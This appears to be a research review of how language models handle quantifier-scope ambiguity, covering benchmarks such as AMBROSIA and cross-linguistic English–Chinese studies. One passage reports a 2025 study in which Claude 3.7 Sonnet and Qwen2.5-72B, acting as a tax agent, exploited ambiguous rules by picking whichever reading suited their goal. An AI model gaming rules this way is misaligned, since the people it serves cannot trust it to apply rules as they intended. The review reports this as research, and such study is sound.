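The sentences in MQNLI have two quantifiers but only one reading, because scope in that dataset always follows word order. An ordinary English sentence such as "every child climbed a tree" has two readings. A model can pick the reading that people prefer without recognising that the other exists, because always picking the most plausible reading would usually match people's choice.

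In *Scope Ambiguities in Large Language Models*, Kamath, Schuster and colleagues (2024) tested the two abilities in separate experiments. They used almost 1,000 scope-ambiguous sentences and versions of GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Some sentences contain two quantifiers, while others combine a quantifier with a negation ("I didn't pass all of my exams") or an adverb ("Bachi usually meets two professors").

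### Choosing the reading people prefer

For the first experiment, the researchers took sentences from logic puzzles in the Law School Admission Test and wrote two options for each sentence, one per reading. One sentence says that six chairs are evenly spaced around a circular table. Its options are that the chairs are all around the same table and that they aren't. The researchers asked chat models which option was more likely. For the other models, they ended the prompt just before the letter of the chosen option and checked whether the model continued with "A" or "B".

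The researchers kept only sentences for which at least 75 per cent of people chose the same option, and counted that option as correct. This left 153 sentences, of which people preferred the surface reading for 112 and the inverse reading for 41. Each sentence appeared twice, once with each order of the options, so guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. As a control, the researchers gave the models the options without the sentence. A new group of 68 English speakers provided the human baseline.

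| | Accuracy (%) | Surface reading preferred (%) | Inverse reading preferred (%) | Accuracy without the sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90 | 89 | 91 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 98 | 98 | 99 | 75 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 91 | 94 | 84 | 75 |
| Llama 2 70B | 88 | 88 | 87 | 70 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80 | 81 | 77 | 67 |
| Llama 2 13B | 71 | 73 | 65 | 63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 58 | 57 | 61 | 67 |
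| GPT-3 | 58 | 58 | 57 | 58 |

The best models clearly did not choose the surface reading every time. That strategy would score 73 per cent, but it would be wrong about every sentence for which people preferred the inverse reading.

Kamath and colleagues then used GPT-4 to write more items, which people checked and labelled as before. On the resulting 837 sentences, GPT-4 scored 96 per cent, Llama 2 70B scored 89 and text-davinci-003 scored 87. GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it had written most of the items.

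### World knowledge or quantifiers?

In the control, GPT-4 chose correctly 75 per cent of the time without seeing the sentence, so the options alone are often enough to identify the answer. Seeing the sentence raised its accuracy to 98 per cent, but Llama 2 7B did better without the sentence.

But removing the sentence takes away the nouns and verbs as well as the quantifiers, so the control can't show which of them a model used. In Kamath and colleagues' examples, people take "every conference attendee ate a Big Mac" to be about many burgers, and "every conference attendee attended a networking event" to be about one event. Both sentences have the same quantifiers in the same order, so the difference must come from what people know about burgers and events. A model could choose correctly from the words "attendee", "ate" and "Big Mac" alone.

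The researchers see the high scores as a sign that models combine sentence structure with world knowledge, as people do. The models' choices resemble people's, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of structure from the effect of knowledge.

A model also doesn't need the inverse reading to choose the option with one networking event. As with the children and the tree, the inverse reading entails the surface reading, so a model with only the surface reading could choose this option because it is the most likely way for that reading to be true.

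A better control would keep the content words and change which readings the grammar allows. The pair from Ruys and Winter described earlier does this, because "some inhabitant of every midwestern city" can refer to a different person for each city, but "someone who inhabits every midwestern city" can't. A model that relied on world knowledge would interpret both phrases as referring to a different person for each city.

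### Comparing follow-up sentences

The second experiment used sentences for which people have no strong preference, and measured how likely a model found two follow-up sentences. "Bachi usually meets two professors" has these readings and follow-ups:

- On the surface reading, Bachi usually meets some two professors, possibly different ones each time. A suitable follow-up is "It's a different pair each time."
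- On the inverse reading, there are two particular professors whom Bachi usually meets. A suitable follow-up is "He likes those two professors."

Each item also has a control sentence, which resembles the ambiguous one but allows only the inverse follow-up. For this item it could be "Bachi usually meets the same two professors". With I for the inverse follow-up and S for the surface one, the sensitivity score is:

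α = log [P(I | control) / P(S | control)] − log [P(I | ambiguous) / P(S | ambiguous)]

Suppose a model assigns the inverse follow-up 16 times the probability of the surface one after the control, but only twice the probability after the ambiguous sentence. With natural logarithms, the score is log 16 − log 2, or about 2.1. A positive score means the surface follow-up is relatively more likely after the ambiguous sentence than after the control, as it should be.

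This design controls for world knowledge better than the first experiment. Any bias in a model towards people liking the professors they meet raises the probability of "He likes those two professors" after both sentences, so it largely cancels out.

For comparison, 140 English speakers rated how natural each follow-up sounded on a scale from 1 to 7. Kamath and colleagues rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1 and put them into the same formula. They started with 38 handwritten items and dropped nine because the score calculated from the human ratings was negative. They later built a larger set of 110 items with GPT-4's help. They could not test GPT-4 because they had no access to its probabilities.

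| Model | Positive scores, 29 items (%) | Correlation with people, 29 items | Positive scores, 110 items (%) | Correlation with people, 110 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 52 | 0.32 | 80 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2 13B | 90 | 0.49 | 92 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 93 | 0.38 | 88 | 0.36 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 100 | 0.62 | 90 | 0.48 |

The scores of text-davinci-003 were positive for all 29 original items and matched people's scores most closely. Still, a correlation of 0.62 accounts for only about 38 per cent of the variation between items, and a correlation of 0.48 for about 23 per cent. On the smaller set, six of the 13 models had no statistically significant correlation with people.

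### Does a positive score require both readings?

Kamath and colleagues conclude that several models are sensitive to the presence of more than one reading. But a model with only one reading can also get a positive score, as these invented figures show:

| Readings the model has | Inverse to surface follow-up, after the ambiguous sentence | Inverse to surface follow-up, after the control | Score |
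|---|---|---|---|
| both | 2 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 2.1 |
| surface only | 1 to 16 | 16 to 1 | 5.5 |
| inverse only | 16 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 0 |

A model that lacks the inverse reading gets the highest score, so a positive score is evidence that a model has the surface reading of the ambiguous sentence, but not that it also has the inverse one. The surface reading is the easier of the two because it is the default. The correlations with people's scores don't show that models have the inverse reading either, because people's scores come from the same formula and would also be high for an item whose inverse reading they found hard to get.

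A second control could test for the inverse reading by allowing only the surface one, as "Bachi usually meets two randomly chosen professors" does. A model that recognises both readings should assign a relatively higher probability to "He likes those two professors" after the ambiguous sentence than after this control.

Simple cues may also explain part of the result. In the example above, "different" in the follow-up clashes with "same" in the control, and a model could detect that without working out scope. Kamath and colleagues note that the contrasts in their larger set were clearer and often came from grammatical cues instead of world knowledge. They suggest this is why GPT-2 did better on it. For GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters, the share of positive scores rose from 52 per cent on the smaller set to 80 per cent on the larger one.

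The models did much worse when asked about the readings directly. The questions followed a format that Alisa Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, in which a model judges whether it is true that a sentence may, may not, cannot or can only have a given meaning. Guessing would score 50 per cent. On a sample of the same items, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 64 per cent, and the Llama 2 models scored between 44 and 59.

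Kamath and colleagues suggest that models may capture the ambiguity implicitly but be unable to report it. This is possible, because questions about language can underestimate what a model has learned. But the two tests also have different requirements. A model needs both readings to recognise that a sentence may have one meaning but need not, while it can get a positive score on the follow-ups with only one.

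### Questions with two database queries

Saparina and Lapata (2024), in *AMBROSIA*, tested both readings at once. They gave models questions about a database and asked for queries in SQL, the standard language for retrieving information from databases. The benchmark contains 501 questions with a scope ambiguity, and each reading corresponds to a different query. One of the questions is "What activities does each gym offer?":

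| Reading | What the query returns |
|---|---|
| distributive: for each gym, which activities does it offer? | a list of every gym with its activities |
| collective: which activities do all the gyms offer? | only the shared activities, such as yoga |

A program ran both queries for every item to make sure they returned different, non-empty results. A model that misses a reading therefore fails to produce one of the two results, so the error is easy to detect.

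The best model overall was Llama 3 70B. When Saparina and Lapata told it that questions might be ambiguous and that it should write a query for each interpretation, it found both readings for only 2.9 per cent of the scope questions. The figure was 1.1 per cent when they instead gave it ordinary instructions and took its five most probable queries.

By the paper's figures, the model found exactly one reading for about 77 per cent of the ambiguous questions and neither for about 20 per cent. Trouble with SQL can't explain why it so rarely found both. Each question also came with two unambiguous versions, one for each reading, and the model wrote the right query for 90.4 per cent of these, so it must have got both versions right for at least 80 per cent of the questions.

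The model also favoured distributive readings, which made up about 83 per cent of its correct readings when it got at least one query right. In the gym question, the distributive reading applies "each gym" before "what", although "each gym" comes later in the sentence. A general preference for surface scope would have favoured the collective reading. The word "each" may be responsible, since it suggests going through the gyms one by one, or the preference may come from an expectation that people usually want to know what each gym offers. The benchmark doesn't distinguish these explanations, so world knowledge could still explain the model's choice of reading. Leaving out the other reading is still an error, because the instructions asked for all of them.

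People might miss the collective reading too. The annotators who wrote the questions also wrote out both interpretations, so they were looking for two. Someone who saw only "What activities does each gym offer?" might not think to ask which activities all the gyms share. A low score on AMBROSIA is therefore good evidence that a model does not list both readings on request, but weaker evidence that it does worse than an ordinary reader would.

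### Models from 2025 and 2026

There appear to be no published results on AMBROSIA's scope questions alone for models from 2025 or 2026. Recent studies report them together with the benchmark's two other kinds of ambiguity. In one kind, it is unclear what a phrase modifies. For example, in "show screenwriters and editors on a work-for-hire", the contract may apply to both groups or only to the editors. The other kind is vagueness, as when "bank" could mean the company or a branch. Across all three kinds, two earlier models, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, found every reading for 1.9 per cent and 0.4 per cent of the ambiguous questions respectively.

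Models find more readings when they first describe them in words. In *Disambiguate First, Parse Later*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B to list the possible interpretations of each question, then had a second model turn each interpretation into SQL. This raised the share of questions for which every reading was found from 0.9 to 16.9 per cent. Adding another model, trained to supply missing interpretations, raised it to 18.8 per cent.

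Some of that gain probably came from better SQL. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the queries in the original condition, but Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a larger model specialised in code, wrote them in the new one. Even when given the correct interpretations written by people, Qwen2.5-Coder produced every query for only 49 per cent of the questions. So a missing query in these pooled results does not always mean that the model missed a reading, unlike in the scope results for Llama 3 70B.

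Larger models and written reasoning have not solved the problem. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, instructed Qwen3 models to look for different interpretations and tested them on 131 ambiguous questions from AMBROSIA.

| Model | Every reading found (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, instructions only | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 235B, instructions only | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 235B, version trained to reason at length | 12.2 |
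| Qwen3 4B, trained on correct queries and interpretations | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained by reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

The reinforcement learning rewarded the model for giving all the correct answers to ambiguous questions and for not adding wrong answers to unambiguous ones. After this training, a small model did far better than one almost 60 times its size, so small models can learn the ability, but ordinary training does not reliably produce it.

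What the small model learned about scope is less clear. All of AMBROSIA's scope questions use the same database layout and query template. A model trained on them could learn a lexical heuristic, writing both template queries whenever a question has the form "what … does each …". Training also raised the share of questions for which the model found every reading on a second benchmark, AmbiQT, from 9.3 to 49.1 per cent. But AmbiQT's ambiguities come from overlapping tables and columns, so this improvement does not show that the model can find the second reading of a new kind of sentence with two quantifiers. *ARCS* (2026) criticises AMBROSIA more generally for its predefined templates and artificial databases, whose tables have only three to five rows.

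Yin, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Ambiguity*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, on 440 questions, 131 of them ambiguous. Asked simply to write a query for each interpretation, it found every reading for at most 40 of the ambiguous questions, or 31 per cent. Its score across all 440 questions was higher, at 59.0 per cent, but the other 309 questions have only one reading. The limit of 40 can be worked out from the fact that the model found at least one reading for 79.7 per cent of all the questions. The gap between 79.7 and 59.0 per cent is about 91 questions, which must all be ambiguous ones for which it missed a reading.

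Sonnet 4.5 did better when Yin and colleagues divided the work between copies of it. One copy proposed the most likely interpretation, and another had to look for a different one that the question also supported. A program then ran the queries and discarded any interpretation that gave the same result as another. The same kind of calculation shows that the model found every reading for between 24 and 77 of the 131 ambiguous questions. However, the prompts included a worked example of each kind of ambiguity, which showed the model what to look for. The method also produced more results than the answer key contained for a third of the 440 questions.

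Telling ambiguous inputs from unambiguous ones is also hard. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) had a language model generate possible clarifications of an input and measured ambiguity by how much they varied. Averaged over three datasets (AMBROSIA, a set of general questions, and a set of questions about images), this measure ranked an ambiguous input above an unambiguous one about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

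Models may nevertheless have information about ambiguity that doesn't show in their answers. *Trick or Neat* (Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) found that models could not reliably identify ambiguous sentences when asked, although linear probes could detect the ambiguity in the models' hidden states. The study covered ambiguities of syntax, word meaning and sound, and nobody appears to have run the same comparison for quantifier scope.

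A model's choices can also provide evidence that it recognises a second reading, even when it isn't asked about ambiguity. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) uses rules of the form "A and B or C", whose meaning depends on whether "and" or "or" applies first. In one scenario, the model acts as a tax agent and has to apply such a rule to a client, who would pay 30 per cent on one reading and 10 per cent on the other. A matching item swaps the two rates, so a model that always used the same reading would choose the higher rate half the time.

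When given ambiguous rules, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B tended to switch to whichever reading suited their goal, which they could do only if both readings were available. Smaller models trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs did not do this. The rules contained connectives instead of quantifiers, but the ambiguity is similar because it also depends on which operator applies first. The strongest models of 2025 could therefore use both readings of some ambiguous sentences when doing so suited their goal, even though models from the same year usually left out one reading when asked to list the readings for a database.

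## Do models prefer the same scope readings as people across languages?

English and Mandarin Chinese use nearly the same word order for "a child climbed every tree", but many English speakers accept the inverse reading, in which a different child climbed each tree, while Chinese speakers mostly reject it. A general preference for applying the first quantifier first would affect both languages equally, so it can't explain this difference. A model that has learned both grammars should therefore accept the inverse reading more readily in English than in Chinese.

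### What English and Chinese speakers accept

In *Chinese Scope*, Scontras, Tsai and colleagues played recorded sentences to 19 Chinese speakers and 30 English speakers and asked whether each sentence was true of a picture. The table shows how often the speakers said "true".

| Sentence | Picture | Chinese speakers (%) | English speakers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every shark attacked a pirate | different pirates | 100 | 93 |
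| Every shark attacked a pirate | one pirate | 25 | 88 |
| A shark attacked every pirate | one shark | 76 | 100 |
| A shark attacked every pirate | different sharks | 0 | 56 |

Only the last row tests for the inverse reading, because the surface reading is true in the other three. Scontras and colleagues conclude that Chinese doesn't allow inverse scope in sentences with two quantifiers. They reject an earlier study that found the opposite, because it used only "every … a" sentences.

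The second row calls for some caution, because Chinese speakers usually rejected its sentence even though the surface reading was true. They were apparently judging more than truth. The wording may also explain part of the gap between the languages. The Chinese version of the last sentence begins with a word meaning "there is", and its word for "a" also means "one". English speakers accepted a similarly worded sentence, "there is one shark that attacked every pirate", only 11 per cent of the time when different sharks attacked the pirates, which was not significantly different from zero at the 5 per cent level.

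However, reading times support the contrast. In *Scope Interpretation*, He and Fang (2025) studied sentences where "a" comes before "every" and also found the inverse reading less accessible in Chinese than in English.

### Turning probabilities into preferences

Fang, Li and Cong (2025), in *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, tested seven models on this contrast. Two other publications, *Understanding Quantifier Scope with Large Language Models* (2025) and *Semantic Capacity in Language Learners and LLMs* (2026), appear to report the same experiments, although the 2026 paper adds a test with personas. The method was as follows:

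1. The researchers wrote 60 sentences in each language, half like "every child climbed a tree" and half like "a child climbed every tree".
2. They paired each sentence with two short stories, one that fitted the surface reading and one that fitted the inverse reading.
3. They measured the sentence's surprisal after each story.
4. They counted the reading with the lower surprisal as the model's preference.

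The models date from 2018 to 2023 and have between 82 million and 7 billion parameters. Each cell in the table gives the average surprisal after the surface story, then after the inverse story.

| Model | "every … a", English | "every … a", Chinese | "a … every", English | "a … every", Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1.6 / 1.8 | 3.7 / 3.7 | 2.6 / 2.6 | 3.3 / 3.3 |
| BERT-large | 1.4 / 1.7 | 4.0 / 3.4 | 2.5 / 2.6 | 4.9 / 4.0 |
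| DistilGPT2 | 3.5 / 4.0 | 2.0 / 2.2 | 4.7 / 4.4 | 2.3 / 2.3 |
| GPT-2, English | 3.4 / 3.8 | 1.9 / 2.1 | 4.6 / 4.3 | 2.2 / 2.0 |
| GPT-2, Chinese | 3.9 / 4.0 | 1.9 / 1.8 | 4.2 / 4.2 | 2.5 / 2.4 |
| Llama, English | 3.1 / 3.4 | 1.4 / 1.6 | 4.4 / 4.0 | 2.0 / 1.8 |
| Llama, Chinese | 3.2 / 3.6 | 3.2 / 3.4 | 4.3 / 4.0 | 5.1 / 4.9 |

Fang and colleagues report that most models preferred surface scope, as people do, but this holds only for "every … a" sentences. In English, all seven models had lower surprisal after the surface story for these sentences, and the difference was significant for six of them. For "a … every" sentences, all the significant differences favored the inverse reading, whereas people preferred the surface reading for both kinds of sentence.

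The result for "every … a" is weak evidence about scope, because a model with only the surface reading could accept these sentences after both stories. It might prefer the first story just because it expects the children to climb different trees. The "a … every" sentences are the better test, and on them the models did not behave like people.

The wording of the stories may explain why. In the example the paper prints for "a child climbed every tree", the surface story is about "a boy" and never uses the word "child", while the inverse story mentions "children" repeatedly and "each child" once. Language models tend to assign higher probability to words that have already appeared, so this alone could make the sentence more probable after the inverse story. The Chinese versions of these two stories differ in the same way.

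Another problem is that in the printed Chinese stories for "every child climbed a tree", the surface story contains the test sentence word for word, but the inverse story doesn't. Both English stories contain it. This is only one example from each language, but most of the differences in the table are so small that repeated words could plausibly explain them.

### BERT's contrast between the languages

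Fang and colleagues tested whether models had learned that Chinese restricts inverse scope by comparing each model's surprisal after the inverse stories in English and Chinese. For "every … a", BERT-base averaged 1.8 in English and 3.7 in Chinese, and BERT-large 1.7 and 3.4. The researchers conclude that inverse scope was less likely in Chinese for the BERT models, as it is for people. The English Llama model and all the GPT-2 models showed the reverse pattern. The Chinese Llama model showed the human pattern only for "a … every".

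But BERT's surprisal was also higher in Chinese after the surface stories. BERT had learned mainly from English text, so it probably found Chinese sentences harder to predict whatever they meant. A better measure is how much more surprising a sentence is after the inverse story than after the surface one, compared between the languages. With S for surprisal, that is:

[S(inverse, Chinese) − S(surface, Chinese)] − [S(inverse, English) − S(surface, English)]

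The human pattern would give a positive value, because the inverse reading should be at a greater disadvantage in Chinese. For BERT-large on "every … a", the value is (3.4 − 4.0) − (1.7 − 1.4) = −0.9. All seven models have negative values on these sentences. On "a … every", the value is between 0.1 and 0.3 for both Llama models, DistilGPT2 and the English GPT-2, but 0 for BERT-base and −1.0 for BERT-large.

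By this measure, Llama comes slightly closer to the human contrast than BERT does, which is the opposite of what the paper concludes. These values come from rounded averages, and repeated words may still affect them, so they aren't good evidence that Llama has learned the contrast. But they show that BERT's apparent success probably has nothing to do with scope.

Another reason raw surprisal is hard to compare between languages is probably tokenization. For "every … a" in Chinese, the English Llama model had a surprisal of about 1.5, while the Chinese one had a surprisal of about 3.3. The English model's surprisal is probably lower because it splits many Chinese characters into several tokens, the later ones of which are easy to guess, and surely not because it knows Chinese better. The Chinese model has extra tokens for whole characters and words.

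He and Fang also cast doubt on BERT's success in Chinese. They found that BERT-based models resembled people in English but not in Chinese, and they attribute this difference to biases in the training data.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, showed the most human-like contrast between the two languages. Fang and colleagues gave it the same stories and asked it to state the probability that the test sentence would come next. Its probabilities favoured surface scope in 96.7 per cent of Chinese cases and just over 73 per cent of English ones. They don't report the two kinds of sentence separately, so we can't tell whether the contrast holds for "a … every". The Chinese figure could also have been raised by the stories themselves, if many of the Chinese surface-scope stories contain the test sentence, as the printed one does. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the leading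 models of 2026.

### The human similarity score

Fang and colleagues also measured how closely each model matched people overall, using a score from Duan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HLB*, a comparison of 20 models with about 1,900 people on ten language experiments. Suppose P is the distribution of people's responses to an item, Q is the model's distribution and M is the average of the two. The score for the item is:

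1 − ½[KL(P ‖ M) + KL(Q ‖ M)]

KL(P ‖ M) measures how far P is from M and is the sum of P × log(P/M) over the possible responses. With base-2 logarithms, the score is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. The researchers average this score over all the items.

Fang and colleagues took their human data from an earlier study, in which native speakers and learners of both languages rated sentences on a seven-point scale. The GPT models had the highest similarity scores, followed by the Llama models and then the BERT models. Yet the researchers report that BERT shows the contrast between English and Chinese. Both findings can hold because each score compares a model with one group of people and doesn't measure the difference between groups. This invented example gives the percentage of cases in which people or a model accept the inverse reading, followed by the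 model's similarity scores.

| | Accepts in English (%) | Accepts in Chinese (%) | Score, English | Score, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 10 | | |
| Model without a contrast | 35 | 35 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Model with a contrast | 95 | 50 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The second model reproduces most of the human difference between the languages but accepts the inverse reading far too often in both. The first model treats the languages alike but scores higher because its figures are never far from the human ones. Like the second model, BERT could have scored low and still distinguished the languages, but its surprisals suggest that it didn't.

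Fang and colleagues report that most scores were above 0.7 and describe the models' potential to match people as notable. But if there are only two possible responses, a model that chooses between them at random would score at least 0.69. *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (2024) used the same measure of divergence to compare models with people on five-point ratings of adjective-noun pairs. Giving all five ratings equal probability would score 0.66 there, higher than the 0.62 that Llama 2 7B Chat scored. Fang and colleagues don't give a chance baseline or explain how they made surprisals comparable with seven-point ratings. Their models and human participants also saw different versions of the test items.

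The lack of a baseline also affects another of their findings. On "a … every" sentences, the GPT models resembled native English speakers more than native Chinese speakers, which the researchers attribute to the training data being mostly English. Random answers could produce the same pattern. In the shark experiment, English speakers accepted the inverse reading 56 per cent of the time and Chinese speakers never did, so a model that answered at random would score above 0.99 against the English speakers and 0.69 against the Chinese speakers.

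### Monolingual and bilingual personas

In the 2026 paper, Fang and colleagues also gave models personas, such as a monolingual or bilingual speaker of English or Chinese, and report that the personas influenced the models' behaviour. This influence is human-like only if it goes in the same direction as in people, and studies of bilingual people disagree about what that direction is.

UMD Linguistics' *Masha on scope in heritage languages* (2017) describes a study of people who grew up with Mandarin at home but mainly use English as adults. They lacked inverse scope in both languages. *The effect of real-world knowledge on the L2 acquisition of English* (2026) notes that studies have repeatedly found that native Mandarin speakers who learned English later cannot get the inverse reading in English. Based on these results, a bilingual persona should make a model less willing to accept inverse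 scope in English. But in the human data that Fang and colleagues used, learners on the whole acquired the readings of their second language, so the effect should be smaller or absent.

Even a change in the expected direction would be hard to interpret. A persona changes whom the model is imitating, not what it has learned about English or Chinese grammar, and a model could have picked up from its training text that Chinese speakers avoid certain readings.

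### Looking for scope in hidden states

Fang and colleagues argue that scope is a uniquely revealing test of whether models represent meaning beyond surface statistics. This has some merit, because if a model preferred different scope readings in two languages with the same word order, a simple preference for that order couldn't explain the difference. But their evidence consists of output probabilities, which also depend on repeated words, tokenisation and how much Chinese was in a model's training data. They acknowledge that surprisal alone can't show whether Chinese grammar permits a reading.

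In a student thesis, Ramos Fernandez trained linear probes to detect entailment from models' hidden states for English, Spanish, Japanese and Dutch text, and found that what the models encoded differed clearly from what they answered. A model might similarly encode both scope readings in Chinese but express only one.

No published studies appear to use probes or interventions to look for scope readings in hidden states. The closest experiments concern simpler relations. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) used pairs of active and passive sentences. For example, a model reads that a linguist will see a student, then has to complete "the student will be seen by the". The researchers copied hidden states from this prompt into one about an actor to see whether the model would answer "linguist" instead. Copying was most effective from the subject in early layers and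 from the last token in later ones.

An interchange intervention with active and passive sentences could also separate a scope reading from a preference for word order. The base could describe three children who each climbed a different one of three trees, then ask whether "a child climbed every tree" is true. Researchers would choose cases in which the model answers "false", as it should on the surface reading. They would then copy part of a hidden state from sentences in which "different" or "same" settles the scope:

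| Source sentence | Mentioned first | Applies first | Answer if the state holds scope | Answer if it holds "follow" or "reverse" the word order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different child climbed every tree | child | tree | true | true |
| Every tree was climbed by a different child | tree | tree | true | false |
| The same child climbed every tree | child | child | false | false |
| Every tree was climbed by the same child | tree | child | false | true |

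The second and fourth rows distinguish the two explanations. In the source runs, the story should be about one child who climbed only one of the three trees. This makes all four source sentences false, so copying the source's answer would leave the base's answer "false". Copying the number of climbers would not make the base sentence true either.

A state that recorded only the words "different" and "same" would still pass this test, so the researchers would have to repeat the swaps with sources that contain neither word, such as "for every tree, there is a child who climbed it".

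Researchers could then run the same test with a Chinese base sentence. Without a swap, a model that had learned both grammars should usually answer "false" in Chinese and answer "true" more often in English. If a state copied from an English source changed the Chinese answer to "true", the model could use the inverse reading in Chinese but normally would not. If the swap worked only in English, the model might lack the reading in Chinese or represent it differently.
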